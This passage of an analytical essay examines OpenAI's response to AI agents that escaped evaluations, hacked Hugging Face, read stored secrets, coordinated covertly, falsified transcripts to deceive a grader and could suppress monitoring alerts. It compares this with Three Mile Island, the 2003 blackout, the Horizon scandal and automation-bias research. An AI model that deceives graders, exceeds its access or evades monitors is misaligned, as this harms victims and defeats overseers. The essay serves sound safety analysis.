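Even so, I would be surprised if a monitor reading such open reasoning had raised no alert at all.

 

A page would have prevented the break-in only if the person who received it had stopped the evaluation. On June 27, responders knew more than they would have learned from a page, and they let the agents continue. On July 19, the alert came at 12:03 and they began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. At that speed, 30 hours' notice would have been plenty. But the response was too slow for the attack already under way inside OpenAI. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including sensor credentials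 from OpenAI's own security monitoring tool, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* points out.

### New rules for responders

Under OpenAI's revised rules, staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't dismiss a flag as false within 30 minutes. The June 27 flag was correct, so under this rule staff would have been expected to pause the evaluation. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and the people paged can end the experiment themselves.

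The company is also writing down which behaviour staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents. Its plan specifies which teams must join a response and who may pause work, notify affected outsiders or approve a restart. Under such a plan, the team that noticed the message board in May would have had a reason to report it and known whom to tell.

Stopping the agents took a long time even after OpenAI understood what had happened. The company reported on July 23 that it had shut down all workloads using that family of research models. It stopped all training and use of the main model on July 25, then found and shut down another version from the same family on July 29. OpenAI is therefore building tools to halt every evaluation of a given type at once, and is working on a way to end evaluations automatically if the people paged don't respond.

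The escape from a training run on September 20 was an early test of these changes. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and Business Today reports that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, and according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, his complaint alleges that nothing stopped the run automatically and that it continued for two more hours before human reviewers intervened. No court has tested this allegation.

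The two accounts are compatible, because a person can start reviewing an alert long before anyone stops the run. If both are accurate, detection had become very fast, but the response still took far longer than OpenAI's 30-minute limit. Business Today presents it as an advantage that staff could investigate the run while it was still going. They may learn more that way, but the agent stays connected to the internet while they watch.

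An agent may also interfere with alerts, and a 30-minute rule doesn't help if the alert never arrives. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, notes that the lawsuit cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts.

### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI first invited the investigators for two days, then asked them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. They began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the last visit they received a much fuller set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts in all. Even if each transcript were only a million tokens long, one person would need more than 30 years of full-time reading to get through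 them.

Wijk and colleagues gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages and made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. For example, when an agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, their summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators did not catch Sol lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

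Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, often because its computing environment had reset. To estimate how much was missing, the investigators picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the action that created each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between July 7 and 13. They saw only one transcript from before July 6.

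OpenAI could remove any information that wasn't already public, and it allowed at most thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning in the published report. The investigators said that, except where they noted it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledged that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

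These limits leave the main findings about the agents fairly secure. Only very large errors could overturn the finding that 1,200 agents cooperated, and the messages themselves survive. Less is known about the human response, because the investigators had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its investigation. Their seven questions were all about the models and the test, and none was about why staff let the evaluation continue on June 27. The main source for that decision is a single sentence in OpenAI's own report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that the company had published essentially none of its employees' reasoning. This is the most important omission for judging the sixth premise. The lawsuit might eventually fill it, since CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta accuses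 the company of ignoring or missing signs of the escapes.

### Whether agents falsified the logs

At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contained false entries, which showed one command when the agent had run another. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests. The agents were trying to deceive the test's automatic grader, which they wrongly believed would read their transcripts, and the investigators saw no sign of attempts to deceive people. At least 20% of the agents expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts.

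OpenAI also describes agents trying to erase or alter their records. But it states that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool-use records affected the logs its graders and monitors see.

The two claims conflict if those logs are the same records that the investigators read. Both can be true if OpenAI means that no agent changed an entry after the system had stored it. The investigators also found no case in which an agent succeeded in doing that. A log can accurately record what an agent's tools reported even when those reports were false. OpenAI may also be referring to other attempts, because it makes the statement while discussing how models gamed their tasks in training. Neither report settles the question. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

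OpenAI's statement therefore offers limited reassurance, because a monitor needs to know what an agent did, and an unaltered log of false reports doesn't show that. The falsified transcripts did show the agents preparing the deception, so a careful reader could have become suspicious. More elaborate falsification might be harder to spot, and the investigators could not rule out having missed some.

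One protection is to compare transcripts with records that the agent can't reach, as OpenAI does in the last layer of its monitoring. But the agents who obtained the monitoring tool's credentials on July 19 could perhaps have interfered with a second set of records too, although neither report describes them doing so. Agents had also gained administrator access to the machines that held the message board, a day before OpenAI copied the board for the investigators. The investigators think it unlikely that agents altered the board in any important way, but could not rule it out.

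### Discovery and disclosure

Detection lag ends when the responsible people understand what happened, but outsiders may not hear about it until much later. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports the allegation that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026. OpenAI sent notice of that incident nearly three months later. Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during testing. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) dates the evaluations behind Anthropic's breaches back to April.

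| Incident | Began | Developer discovered it | Developer disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover of OpenAI's package service | June 26 | July 5 | July 6, to JFrog |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | July 11 | July 20 | July 20, to Hugging Face; July 21, to the public |
| Access to Australian government websites | June | By the time of its notice | Nearly three months later |
| Anthropic's evaluation breaches | From April | By July 30 | July 30 |
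| Escape from an OpenAI training run | September 20 | Flagged within 15 minutes | Later in September |

These dates give only an upper limit on the detection lag, about three months in the Australian case and up to four months in the Anthropic case. Either developer may have found out late, or found out early and waited to tell anyone. Better monitoring would help with late discovery, but late disclosure requires firmer rules about whom to notify and when. Both delays harm the people affected in much the same way, because they can't change stolen passwords or check their records until they know.

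The Hugging Face case shows that an investigation can move much faster when both sides share their evidence. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts, and Hugging Face had evidence of what the intruder did on its servers. When OpenAI wrote on July 17 to ask about its own data, neither company connected the transcripts to the intrusion. Three days later they compared credentials and found the link within a day. By then, Hugging Face had reported the attack to the FBI. A victim with weaker security might never have noticed the intrusion, leaving OpenAI to discover it alone.

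The lawsuit also suggests that many incidents may remain undisclosed. According to the complaint, as reported by IBTimes UK, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 cases of losing control of its agents but had told investigators of more than 80. If both numbers count the same kind of event, the public has heard of at most about a third of them. The larger number counts losses of control, not successful attacks, and the claims remain unproven. California also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give the state detailed information about all the incidents the company knows of (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

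OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published and to its new framework for identifying misconduct by agents. He has a point about the comparison with other companies, because a developer that searches its records thoroughly will find more incidents than one that doesn't. A high count can therefore reflect better monitoring or worse behaviour.

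Counts from different sources are hard to compare for the same reason. METR's May 2026 report documented 44 incidents across Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, about half the number that OpenAI alone had reportedly acknowledged by November. The Decoder reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, METR called on companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the most serious ones. METR wants those researchers to be able to interview staff, run the models involved and examine their training data. It acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could give the public the basic facts sooner.

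## How operators come to trust a faulty instrument

On June 27, OpenAI's responders had a correct alert and let the evaluation continue. People also make the opposite mistake and trust a faulty or silent instrument over good evidence of trouble. Psychologists call it automation complacency when people check a system less after finding it reliable, and automation bias when they give a machine's output too much weight relative to other evidence. Accident investigators described both behaviours long before anyone used AI models as monitors.

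### The valve light at Three Mile Island

Shortly after 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, a relief valve opened to release it, and the reactor shut itself down. All of this was normal. Thirteen seconds into the accident, the pressure had fallen far enough for the relief valve to close, but the valve stuck open and cooling water kept pouring out.

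A light on the control panel went off at about that time, and the operators concluded that the valve had shut. According to the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, the light going off showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close. The plant had installed the light after the same valve stuck open a year earlier.

The light would go off whether the valve closed or stuck open, so it gave no information about which had happened, but the operators treated it as a direct reading of the valve's position. Suppose, with invented figures, that a valve like this sticks open once in 50 uses, and that the operators then notice three independent signs of a leak, each five times as likely with a stuck valve as with a closed one. The odds that the valve is stuck rise from 1:49 to 125:49, a probability of about 72%. But an operator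 who believes that the light goes off with the valve still open only once in 1,000 times will divide those odds by 1,000 and get a probability of about 0.3%.

The real operators had several such signs. One emergency procedure stated that a temperature of 200°F in the drain pipe below the valve meant the valve was open. The recorded temperature reached 285°F. But a slight leak had kept the pipe hot for some time, and the shift supervisor, William Zewe, thought the valve's brief opening explained the rest. At 4:11 an alarm signalled water collecting in the bottom of the reactor building, and an instrument later showed more than six feet of it. The operators didn't know where it was coming from.

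The water level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor, also misled the operators, who used it to judge how much water the reactor held. The level rose while the reactor was losing water, because steam bubbles forming in the reactor pushed water into the tank. The operators had been trained to avoid overfilling the system, so they cut the emergency water supply from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The Kemeny Commission concluded that if they had left the emergency supply alone, the reactor core would have escaped damage even with the valve stuck open.

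More than 100 alarms went off in the early stages, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that listed the alarms ran more than an hour behind and at one point jammed. Craig Faust, one of the operators, later said he "would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel". A single light that seemed to have a clear meaning was probably more convincing amid so many alarms.

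The operators stopped the leak at 6:22 by closing a backup valve, 2 hours and 22 minutes after the relief valve had opened. Accounts differ on who thought of it. A representative of the reactor's manufacturer had asked by telephone whether the backup valve was shut, and one operator credited a supervisor arriving for the next shift. Neither man would have spent the previous two hours assuming that the relief valve was closed. Damage to the core continued because the operators didn't restore the full emergency water supply for almost another hour.

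Something similar had happened in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. A relief valve stuck open, the pressurizer level rose, and operators wrongly interfered with the emergency water. The incident had no serious consequences because they closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes and the reactor was running at only 9% power. Engineers at the manufacturer and elsewhere recognised the danger, but nobody told other plants what their operators should do.

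An AI agent's closing message that a program works is a proxy of the same kind. The agent can send it whether or not the program works, so somebody has to run the program to find out.

### FirstEnergy's silent alarms

On August 14, 2003, a blackout that began in Ohio left about 50 million people without power. The Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* called it the largest in North American history. FirstEnergy, the utility where the blackout started, relied on software that sounded an alarm when a power line or other important equipment failed, but not when the software itself failed. Early that afternoon, the software stalled while processing an alarm and never produced another.

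The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the official report, reconstructs what happened next from computer records and recorded telephone calls:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm software stalls around this time |
| 14:32 | AEP, a neighbouring utility, calls about a brief failure of a line the companies share; FirstEnergy has no alarm for it |
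| 14:54 | The second of two servers fails; the system pages computer staff, who don't tell the control room |
| 15:05 | A major line touches a tree and fails |
| 15:08 | Computer staff restart the main server, but the alarm software is still frozen |
| 15:19 | AEP calls again; FirstEnergy's operator replies that there have been no alarms |
| 15:32 | A second major line touches a tree and fails |
| 15:35–15:36 | Two power plants, another FirstEnergy control centre and the regional grid coordinator call about disturbances |
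| 15:41 | The line AEP had asked about fails for good |
| 15:42 | An operator tells the computer staff that nothing seems to be updating |
| 16:05:57 | Another major line fails from overload, and the blackout begins to spread |

The operators worked without alarms for 88 minutes before one of them reported the problem, which was 70 minutes after AEP's first call. Investigators calculated that FirstEnergy could still have prevented the wider blackout in the remaining 24 minutes by cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, about an eighth of its total load.

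Most of FirstEnergy's system was still collecting accurate data and sending it to neighbouring companies. If the operators had known that the alarms had failed, they could have checked the lines by hand, but they took the lack of alarms to mean that the system was safe. Some of their paper charts had also stopped updating. The pens kept drawing the last valid reading as a flat line, and there is no sign that any operator noticed.

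Silence at FirstEnergy even made AEP doubt its own evidence. After the 15:19 call, AEP had confirmation from a technician and from equipment at its substation that the line had failed. A minute later, AEP decided to treat the equipment's readings as a "fluke".

Dismissing the first call was understandable. Suppose, using invented figures, that a neighbour's call about a failed line is wrong one time in 20 and the alarm software is down one time in 100. If one call comes in and no alarm sounds, a mistaken caller is about five times as likely as an alarm failure. Two independent callers would both be wrong only one time in 400, so after two calls an alarm failure is nearly four times as likely as two mistakes. After three independent calls, it is about 70 times as likely as three mistakes.

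An operator has to hear about all the calls to reach that conclusion. FirstEnergy's operators seldom told each other what callers had said. They kept separate handwritten logs, and one worked across the hall from the others. If three operators take one call each, each can reasonably dismiss it, even though the three calls together are nearly conclusive.

The computer staff repeated the Three Mile Island mistake with the alarm software. After the restart, diagnostics showed that all the expected processes were running, so the staff concluded that the system was working. They didn't ask the operators whether alarms were coming through. Finding out would have required sending a test alarm and checking whether it reached the control room.

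Many systems send a "heartbeat", a regular signal whose absence raises an alarm. A heartbeat can reveal a complete shutdown, but a program can keep sending it after its real work has stopped. AI monitoring has the same problem, because a dashboard shows no flags both when agents behave well and when the monitor receives nothing. From May to July 2026, OpenAI's monitor probably missed about a tenth of the coding traffic it was meant to cover, and no alert count would have revealed this. A developer can guard against such failures by regularly sending a known bad transcript through the whole system and checking that a person receives the alert.

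FirstEnergy's staff also knew that their alarms could fail, because they had failed before. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by NERC, which oversees the grid's reliability, attributes the blackout to the decisions and omissions of the people and organisations involved rather than to the alarm software.

### The Post Office and the presumption that computers work

In 1999 the British Post Office began installing Horizon, accounting software from Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of them. At the end of each accounting period, they counted their cash and stock, and Horizon compared the total with its own calculation. If Horizon had recorded a customer's £5,000 deposit twice, it would calculate that the branch should have £5,000 more than it did. The Post Office would see a shortfall and require the subpostmaster to make up the difference.

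The Post Office also prosecuted many subpostmasters, and the law made it hard for them to defend themselves. Section 69 of a 1984 act had required anyone who used computer evidence in court to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed that section with effect from 2000, and the Law Gazette reports that the Post Office had wanted the repeal. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that courts in England and Wales have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

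A defendant could in theory rebut the presumption by pointing to a fault, but Fujitsu held the detailed records needed to find one, and the Post Office was the accuser. Many subpostmasters later said that the Horizon helpline had told them nobody else was having problems. Like FirstEnergy's operators, each subpostmaster knew of only one conflict between the computer and other evidence.

The presumption can seem reasonable because most computers are right nearly all the time. But prosecutors look only at the branches where something seems to have gone wrong. Suppose 12,000 branches each submit 12 sets of accounts a year, and Horizon creates a large false shortfall in one set out of 10,000. That makes about 14 false shortfalls a year. If real thefts cause another 30, about a third of the shortfalls are false, although the software gets 99.99% of accounts right. (These figures are invented.)

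Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on the basis of Horizon's data, according to the Law Gazette. Legal Cheek's *Legal presumption in spotlight* gives a similar number, but for prosecutions. In 2024 the UK and Scottish parliaments quashed most of the convictions by legislation.

A group of 555 subpostmasters had sued the Post Office in the High Court. In December 2019, in *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019), Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs, errors and defects in Horizon could cause shortfalls in branch accounts, and had done so. He found the original version not remotely robust. Fujitsu's staff could also change a branch's records remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The *Note on Potential Appeal of Horizon Judgment* (2019), from the Post Office's files, concedes that the Post Office lost "on virtually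 every point". The exception was that the judge considered the current version relatively robust.

Some people at both organisations had known of errors for years. The first entry in the High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019) is a bug that gave about 60 branches incorrect balances. Fujitsu and Post Office staff met to discuss it in 2010. They noted that wider knowledge of the bug could damage branches' confidence in Horizon and affect court cases in which subpostmasters disputed its data. That October, a jury that had not heard about the bug convicted Seema Misra, a subpostmaster, of theft, and she went to prison while pregnant.

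In 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, warned it that a Fujitsu engineer had known of bugs but not disclosed them when giving expert evidence for the prosecution. The public inquiry's first report, published in July 2025, concluded that senior staff at Fujitsu knew the original Horizon system could make errors, and that Post Office staff knew or should have known. The Post Office had nonetheless maintained that Horizon's data was always accurate. Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* notes that the magazine first reported subpostmasters' stories in 2009, and that the Post Office later spent more than £100 million fighting their case in court.

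The operators at Three Mile Island and FirstEnergy wanted to know what was wrong and would have suffered from the failure themselves. The Post Office, however, could recover money from subpostmasters whenever people believed the software, and it had a reputation to protect. The law then placed the burden of proof on the people who doubted the software and had the least access to its records.

The government asked for evidence on changing the presumption in January 2025. Gazette.ie's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules* reports that the ministry was concerned that cases could take longer if prosecutors had to prove that every device worked. This is a serious objection, since a large share of criminal cases now involve messages, photographs or location data. In a reply published in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, Baroness Kidron asked how computer evidence could remain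 above the law if it was going to be so pervasive.

A group of lawyers and computer scientists that included Bev Littlewood had already suggested a compromise. A party relying on computer evidence would first disclose its list of known bugs, its security standards and its record of changes. It would have to prove the system's reliability only if this disclosure raised real doubts. Most cases would need little extra work, because a competent operator should already have these documents.

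In February 2026, members of the House of Lords proposed an amendment to remove the presumption that computer evidence is reliable and make prosecutors reasonably demonstrate that it is, according to Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). On March 10, with the presumption still in force, the Lords discussed making changes through the rules of criminal procedure instead. Hansard records one speaker complaining that this would leave in place "the absurdity that computer evidence is held to be reliable".

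A customer who disputes an AI developer's account of what an agent did could face a similar problem, because the developer holds the transcripts and the list of known faults. Even an unaltered log might not settle the dispute, because it can contain false entries, as the Hugging Face transcripts did.

### Experiments on complacency and bias

Psychologists have measured how often people trust a faulty instrument by giving volunteers an automated aid and making it fail. Accident reports can't show this rate, because investigators study the cases that ended badly.

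In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had 24 people operate a simple flight simulator. The participants kept a moving target centred and managed fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. The system missed some faults, which the participants had to catch. For some participants, the system caught the same share of faults throughout, either 87.5% or 56.25%, while for the others it switched between these two levels every ten minutes.

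Participants whose automation had a constant level of reliability caught only 33% of the faults it missed. Those whose automation varied caught 82%. The automation caught about 72% of faults on average in both conditions, so people and machine together caught roughly

0.72 + 0.28 × 0.33 ≈ 81%

of faults when its reliability was constant, and

0.72 + 0.28 × 0.82 ≈ 95%

when it varied. Changes in the automation's performance seem to have kept people checking.

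In a second experiment, 16 other participants only had to watch the gauges, and they caught the automation's failures equally well in both conditions. Complacency therefore depended on having other work to do, which makes it a particular concern for people who supervise several AI agents while doing their own work.

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested whether people follow a computer even when better evidence contradicts it. Eighty students did a simulated flying task, half of them with an automated aid that pointed out events and recommended actions. The researchers told the students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right.

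On six occasions the aid failed to mention an event that the gauges showed. Students with the aid missed 41% of these events, while students without it missed 3%. On six others the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, and students followed the wrong advice 65% of the time. Researchers call the first kind of mistake an omission error and the second a commission error. FirstEnergy's operators made omission errors when they took the lack of an alarm to mean that there was no fault. Accusing a subpostmaster because of a false shortfall is a commission error.

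The students were not professionals, and nobody's life depended on their choices. But experts make these errors too, according to *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010). Simple practice did not eliminate complacency, and neither instructions nor teamwork prevented bias. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that attention explains much of both. People with several tasks look less often at whatever the automation handles, and sometimes look at the right instrument without taking in what it shows.

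### When it makes sense to check less

Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how people monitor machines, objected to calling people complacent just because they missed a failure. Operators have limited time, so they should rarely check a system that almost never fails. They are complacent only if they check less often than they should.

A short calculation supports him. Suppose each check costs c, failures happen at a rate of λ per hour, and an unnoticed failure costs L per hour. If someone checks every T hours, a failure goes unnoticed for T/2 hours on average, so the total hourly cost is about

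c/T + λLT/2.

This is lowest when

T = √(2c ÷ λL).

In an invented example, a check costs $10, the system fails once in 1,000 hours, and an unnoticed failure costs $1,000 an hour. The best interval between checks is then about 4.5 hours. If the system improves and fails only once in 100,000 hours, the best interval is about 45 hours. Failures become 100 times rarer, but each one goes unnoticed for about 22 hours on average instead of a little over two. Even people who divide their attention perfectly will be slow to discover the rare failures of a very reliable system.

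This justifies infrequent routine checks, but not ignoring evidence that has already arrived. The calls to FirstEnergy required almost no effort from its operators, and each one should have made them think a failure was more likely. The calculation also requires a good estimate of λ. A person who has never seen a monitor miss anything may conclude that it never does, even though its misses are invisible.

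### The value of failures that people can see

Letting people see a system fail occasionally can make them check it more. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some participants experienced wrong diagnoses during training, while others only heard that the aid could be wrong. Those who had experienced its errors checked more of the evidence before accepting later diagnoses, but they still did not check everything they needed to.

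People also tend to miss a larger share of problems when problems are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers search images resembling airport X-rays for particular objects. When half of the images contained a target, the volunteers missed 7% of targets, but when only 1% did, they missed 30%. Airports deal with this by inserting false images of weapons into the X-rays their screeners see, which also lets them measure how many the screeners catch.

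AI developers could likewise plant cases of misconduct among the alerts that people review. In the earlier invented example, a monitor raised about 1,090 alerts a month, of which 90 were real. Adding 100 planted cases would double the share of alerts that deserve action from about 8% to 16%. At 20 minutes each, the planted cases would take about 33 hours to review. If reviewers dismissed 15 of them, the developer could estimate that they also dismiss about 15% of real cases. But the planted cases have to look real, because reviewers who learn to recognise them will do better on the tests than on real alerts.

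People also check differently depending on what they are held accountable for. In a later experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) told some participants they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, and these participants made fewer automation errors. Holding participants accountable for other things, such as how quickly they responded, did not have this effect, which is also relevant to management targets.

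### People supervising AI

Unlike the aids in the older experiments, language models can give plausible reasons for a wrong answer. In a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, Qazi, Ali and colleagues asked 44 physicians to diagnose six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the advice for three of the cases.

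Physicians who received only correct advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received some wrong advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. If the wrong advice affected only the three cases that contained it, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. The trial was small and used a model that is now old, and the advice contained far more errors than a good system would make. Rarer errors would do less damage overall, but each one might be harder to notice, as the rare targets were in the X-ray experiment.

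Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work and collected 936 examples of that use. People with more confidence in the AI reported thinking less critically about its output, while those with more confidence in their own ability reported thinking more critically. The survey relied on self-reports, so it doesn't show how many errors people missed.

Evidence from real supervision of agents is less discouraging. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that new users of Claude Code, its coding agent, let it work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. This increase could reflect growing complacency, but experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have stopped approving routine steps so that they could watch for signs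 of trouble. Anthropic's figures can't establish whether this made them better supervisors. Experienced users may have interrupted more often because they caught more of the agent's errors, or because they gave it harder work, on which it made more errors.

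## How organisations come to trust reassuring figures

At FirstEnergy, a failed alarm system misled the people in the control room. Senior managers seldom watch instruments. They read monthly rates, audit results and summaries, and they can draw the wrong conclusion from these even when they are accurate.

### The injury rate at Texas City

On March 23, 2005, workers at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a unit that made ingredients for petrol. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out. Shortly after 1 p.m. the tower held 158 feet of liquid, while the control system showed 7.9 feet. The liquid overflowed, shot out of a vent stack and formed a cloud of vapour, which exploded. Fifteen people died and 180 were injured.

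The tower's gauge misled its operators, much as the valve light had at Three Mile Island. But the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) gave more weight to what BP's managers had believed for years. They measured safety mainly by the recordable injury rate, the number of work injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers in a year. In July 2004 the refinery told a visiting senior executive that this rate was its best ever. Six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery told supervisors that safety performance in 2005 "may be the best ever".

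Both statements may have been true. An injury rate mostly counts falls, cuts and minor burns, which a company can reduce with handrails, gloves and seat belts. The risk of an explosion depends on whether pipes are corroded and whether relief valves and gauges work. Engineers call the management of such risks process safety. A hypothetical refinery with 2,000 workers and 20 injuries a year has an injury rate of 1.0 per 100 workers. If neglect raised the yearly chance of an explosion from one in 1,000 to one in 50, the rate would still be 1.0 in 49 years out of 50.

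BP also had less reassuring figures. After the accident, it set up the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), or Baker panel, led by former US secretary of state James Baker. The panel obtained counts of "loss of containment" incidents, in which oil, gas or chemicals escape from the equipment, at Texas City. The counts were 399 in 2002, 493 in 2003 and 607 in 2004. Better reporting might explain part of the rise, though the panel thought BP's system probably missed incidents.

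Many people at the refinery were worried. Three workers died there in 2004, and a burst pipe caused a fire that did $30 million of damage. In November, managers showed supervisors a slide titled "Texas City is not a safe place to work". The refinery's safety plan for 2005, dated eight days before the explosion, warned that the site would probably kill someone within 12 to 18 months.

BP's senior executives gave the injury rate more weight than all this. BP's head of health and safety for refining told the Chemical Safety Board that senior executives had considered intervening further at Texas City, but had not done so because injury rates had improved. This is unusually direct evidence that a figure changed a decision. The Baker panel concluded that relying on injury rates had given BP a "false sense of confidence".

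The panel did not think BP was unusual in this. American law required companies to record injuries, so every company had injury figures, but there was no agreed measure of process safety. The federal workplace safety regulator also concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates, so a low rate made an inspection less likely.

### The safety case for the Nimrod

On September 2, 2006, a British military surveillance aircraft called a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. Leaking fuel had reached an exposed hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. Eighteen months earlier, the Ministry of Defence and its contractors had finished the aircraft's safety case, a written argument with supporting evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

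The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate. According to his report, *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the manufacturer BAE Systems drew up the safety case with a project team at the ministry, and the defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish".

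His explanation was that the people involved already assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes the result as a documentary exercise instead of an analytical one. An analyst who is already sure that an aircraft is safe treats a hazard with no data as a gap in the paperwork rather than a reason to investigate.

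BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", including the one that destroyed Nimrod XV230. Haddon-Cave found that the company did not tell its customer how many hazards remained, that QinetiQ approved the work without reading the reports, and that the ministry's team then dealt with the outstanding hazards on an unrealistic basis. Each organisation could take comfort from the involvement of the other two. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* summarises his finding that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

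Thirty years of flying was some evidence of safety. By the rule of three, a fleet that had flown 300,000 hours without such a fire (an invented figure) would have a fire rate below one in 100,000 hours, with 95% confidence. But this holds only if the aircraft and its use stay the same. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* notes that design flaws introduced in 1969, 1979 and 1989 all contributed to the accident, so a safe flight in 1975 was no evidence about the two later ones. If only a tenth of those hours came after the last change, the limit would rise to one fire in 10,000 hours. The aircraft were also ageing, and the air force was using them more heavily, in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq.

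Haddon-Cave's review recommended calling safety cases "risk cases", so that the people writing them would start by asking what could go wrong. His later *Zen and Safety Cases* (2017) did not argue for abolishing such documents.

### JPMorgan's new risk model

BP and the Ministry of Defence drew too much comfort from their evidence, but staff at JPMorgan replaced the measure itself. The bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested its spare deposits, held a large portfolio of credit derivatives. The value of these contracts depends on how likely companies are to default on their debts. The bank measured the portfolio's risk by its value at risk, or VaR, the loss that it expected to exceed on only one trading day in 20.

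In January 2012 the office exceeded its own VaR limit and pushed the whole bank above its limit of $125 million. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, approved a temporary increase to $140 million. At the end of the month the office began using a new VaR model, and its reported VaR dropped from $132 million to $66 million. The portfolio had not become safer, and its net size roughly tripled in the first quarter of 2012, from $51 billion to $157 billion.

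The people who wanted the new value-at-risk (VaR) model worked in the office whose risk it measured. A staff report of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2013), quoted by Common Dreams (2013), describes traders, risk staff and analysts criticising the bank's risk measures and proposing changes that would lower the measured risk. They considered the old model too conservative, and the bank "hurriedly adopted" the new one while the office was over its limits. The magazine CFO reports that the man who developed the new model had never built a VaR model before and did not get the support he asked for.

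Their criticism may have been sincere, since risk models can be too conservative. But the new model also contained a mistake, which Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) traces to a formula in a spreadsheet. The formula was supposed to divide the change in a rate by the average of its old and new values, but it divided by their sum. For a rise from 100 to 110, the two calculations are

10 ÷ 105 ≈ 9.5% and 10 ÷ 210 ≈ 4.8%.

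The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so the spreadsheet halved every change and made the market look half as volatile. Nobody has established how much of the drop in VaR came from this error. An error in the other direction would have pushed the office even further over its limits, and somebody would probably have looked for it the same day. People check unwelcome results more carefully than welcome ones, so the errors that go unnoticed tend to be reassuring.

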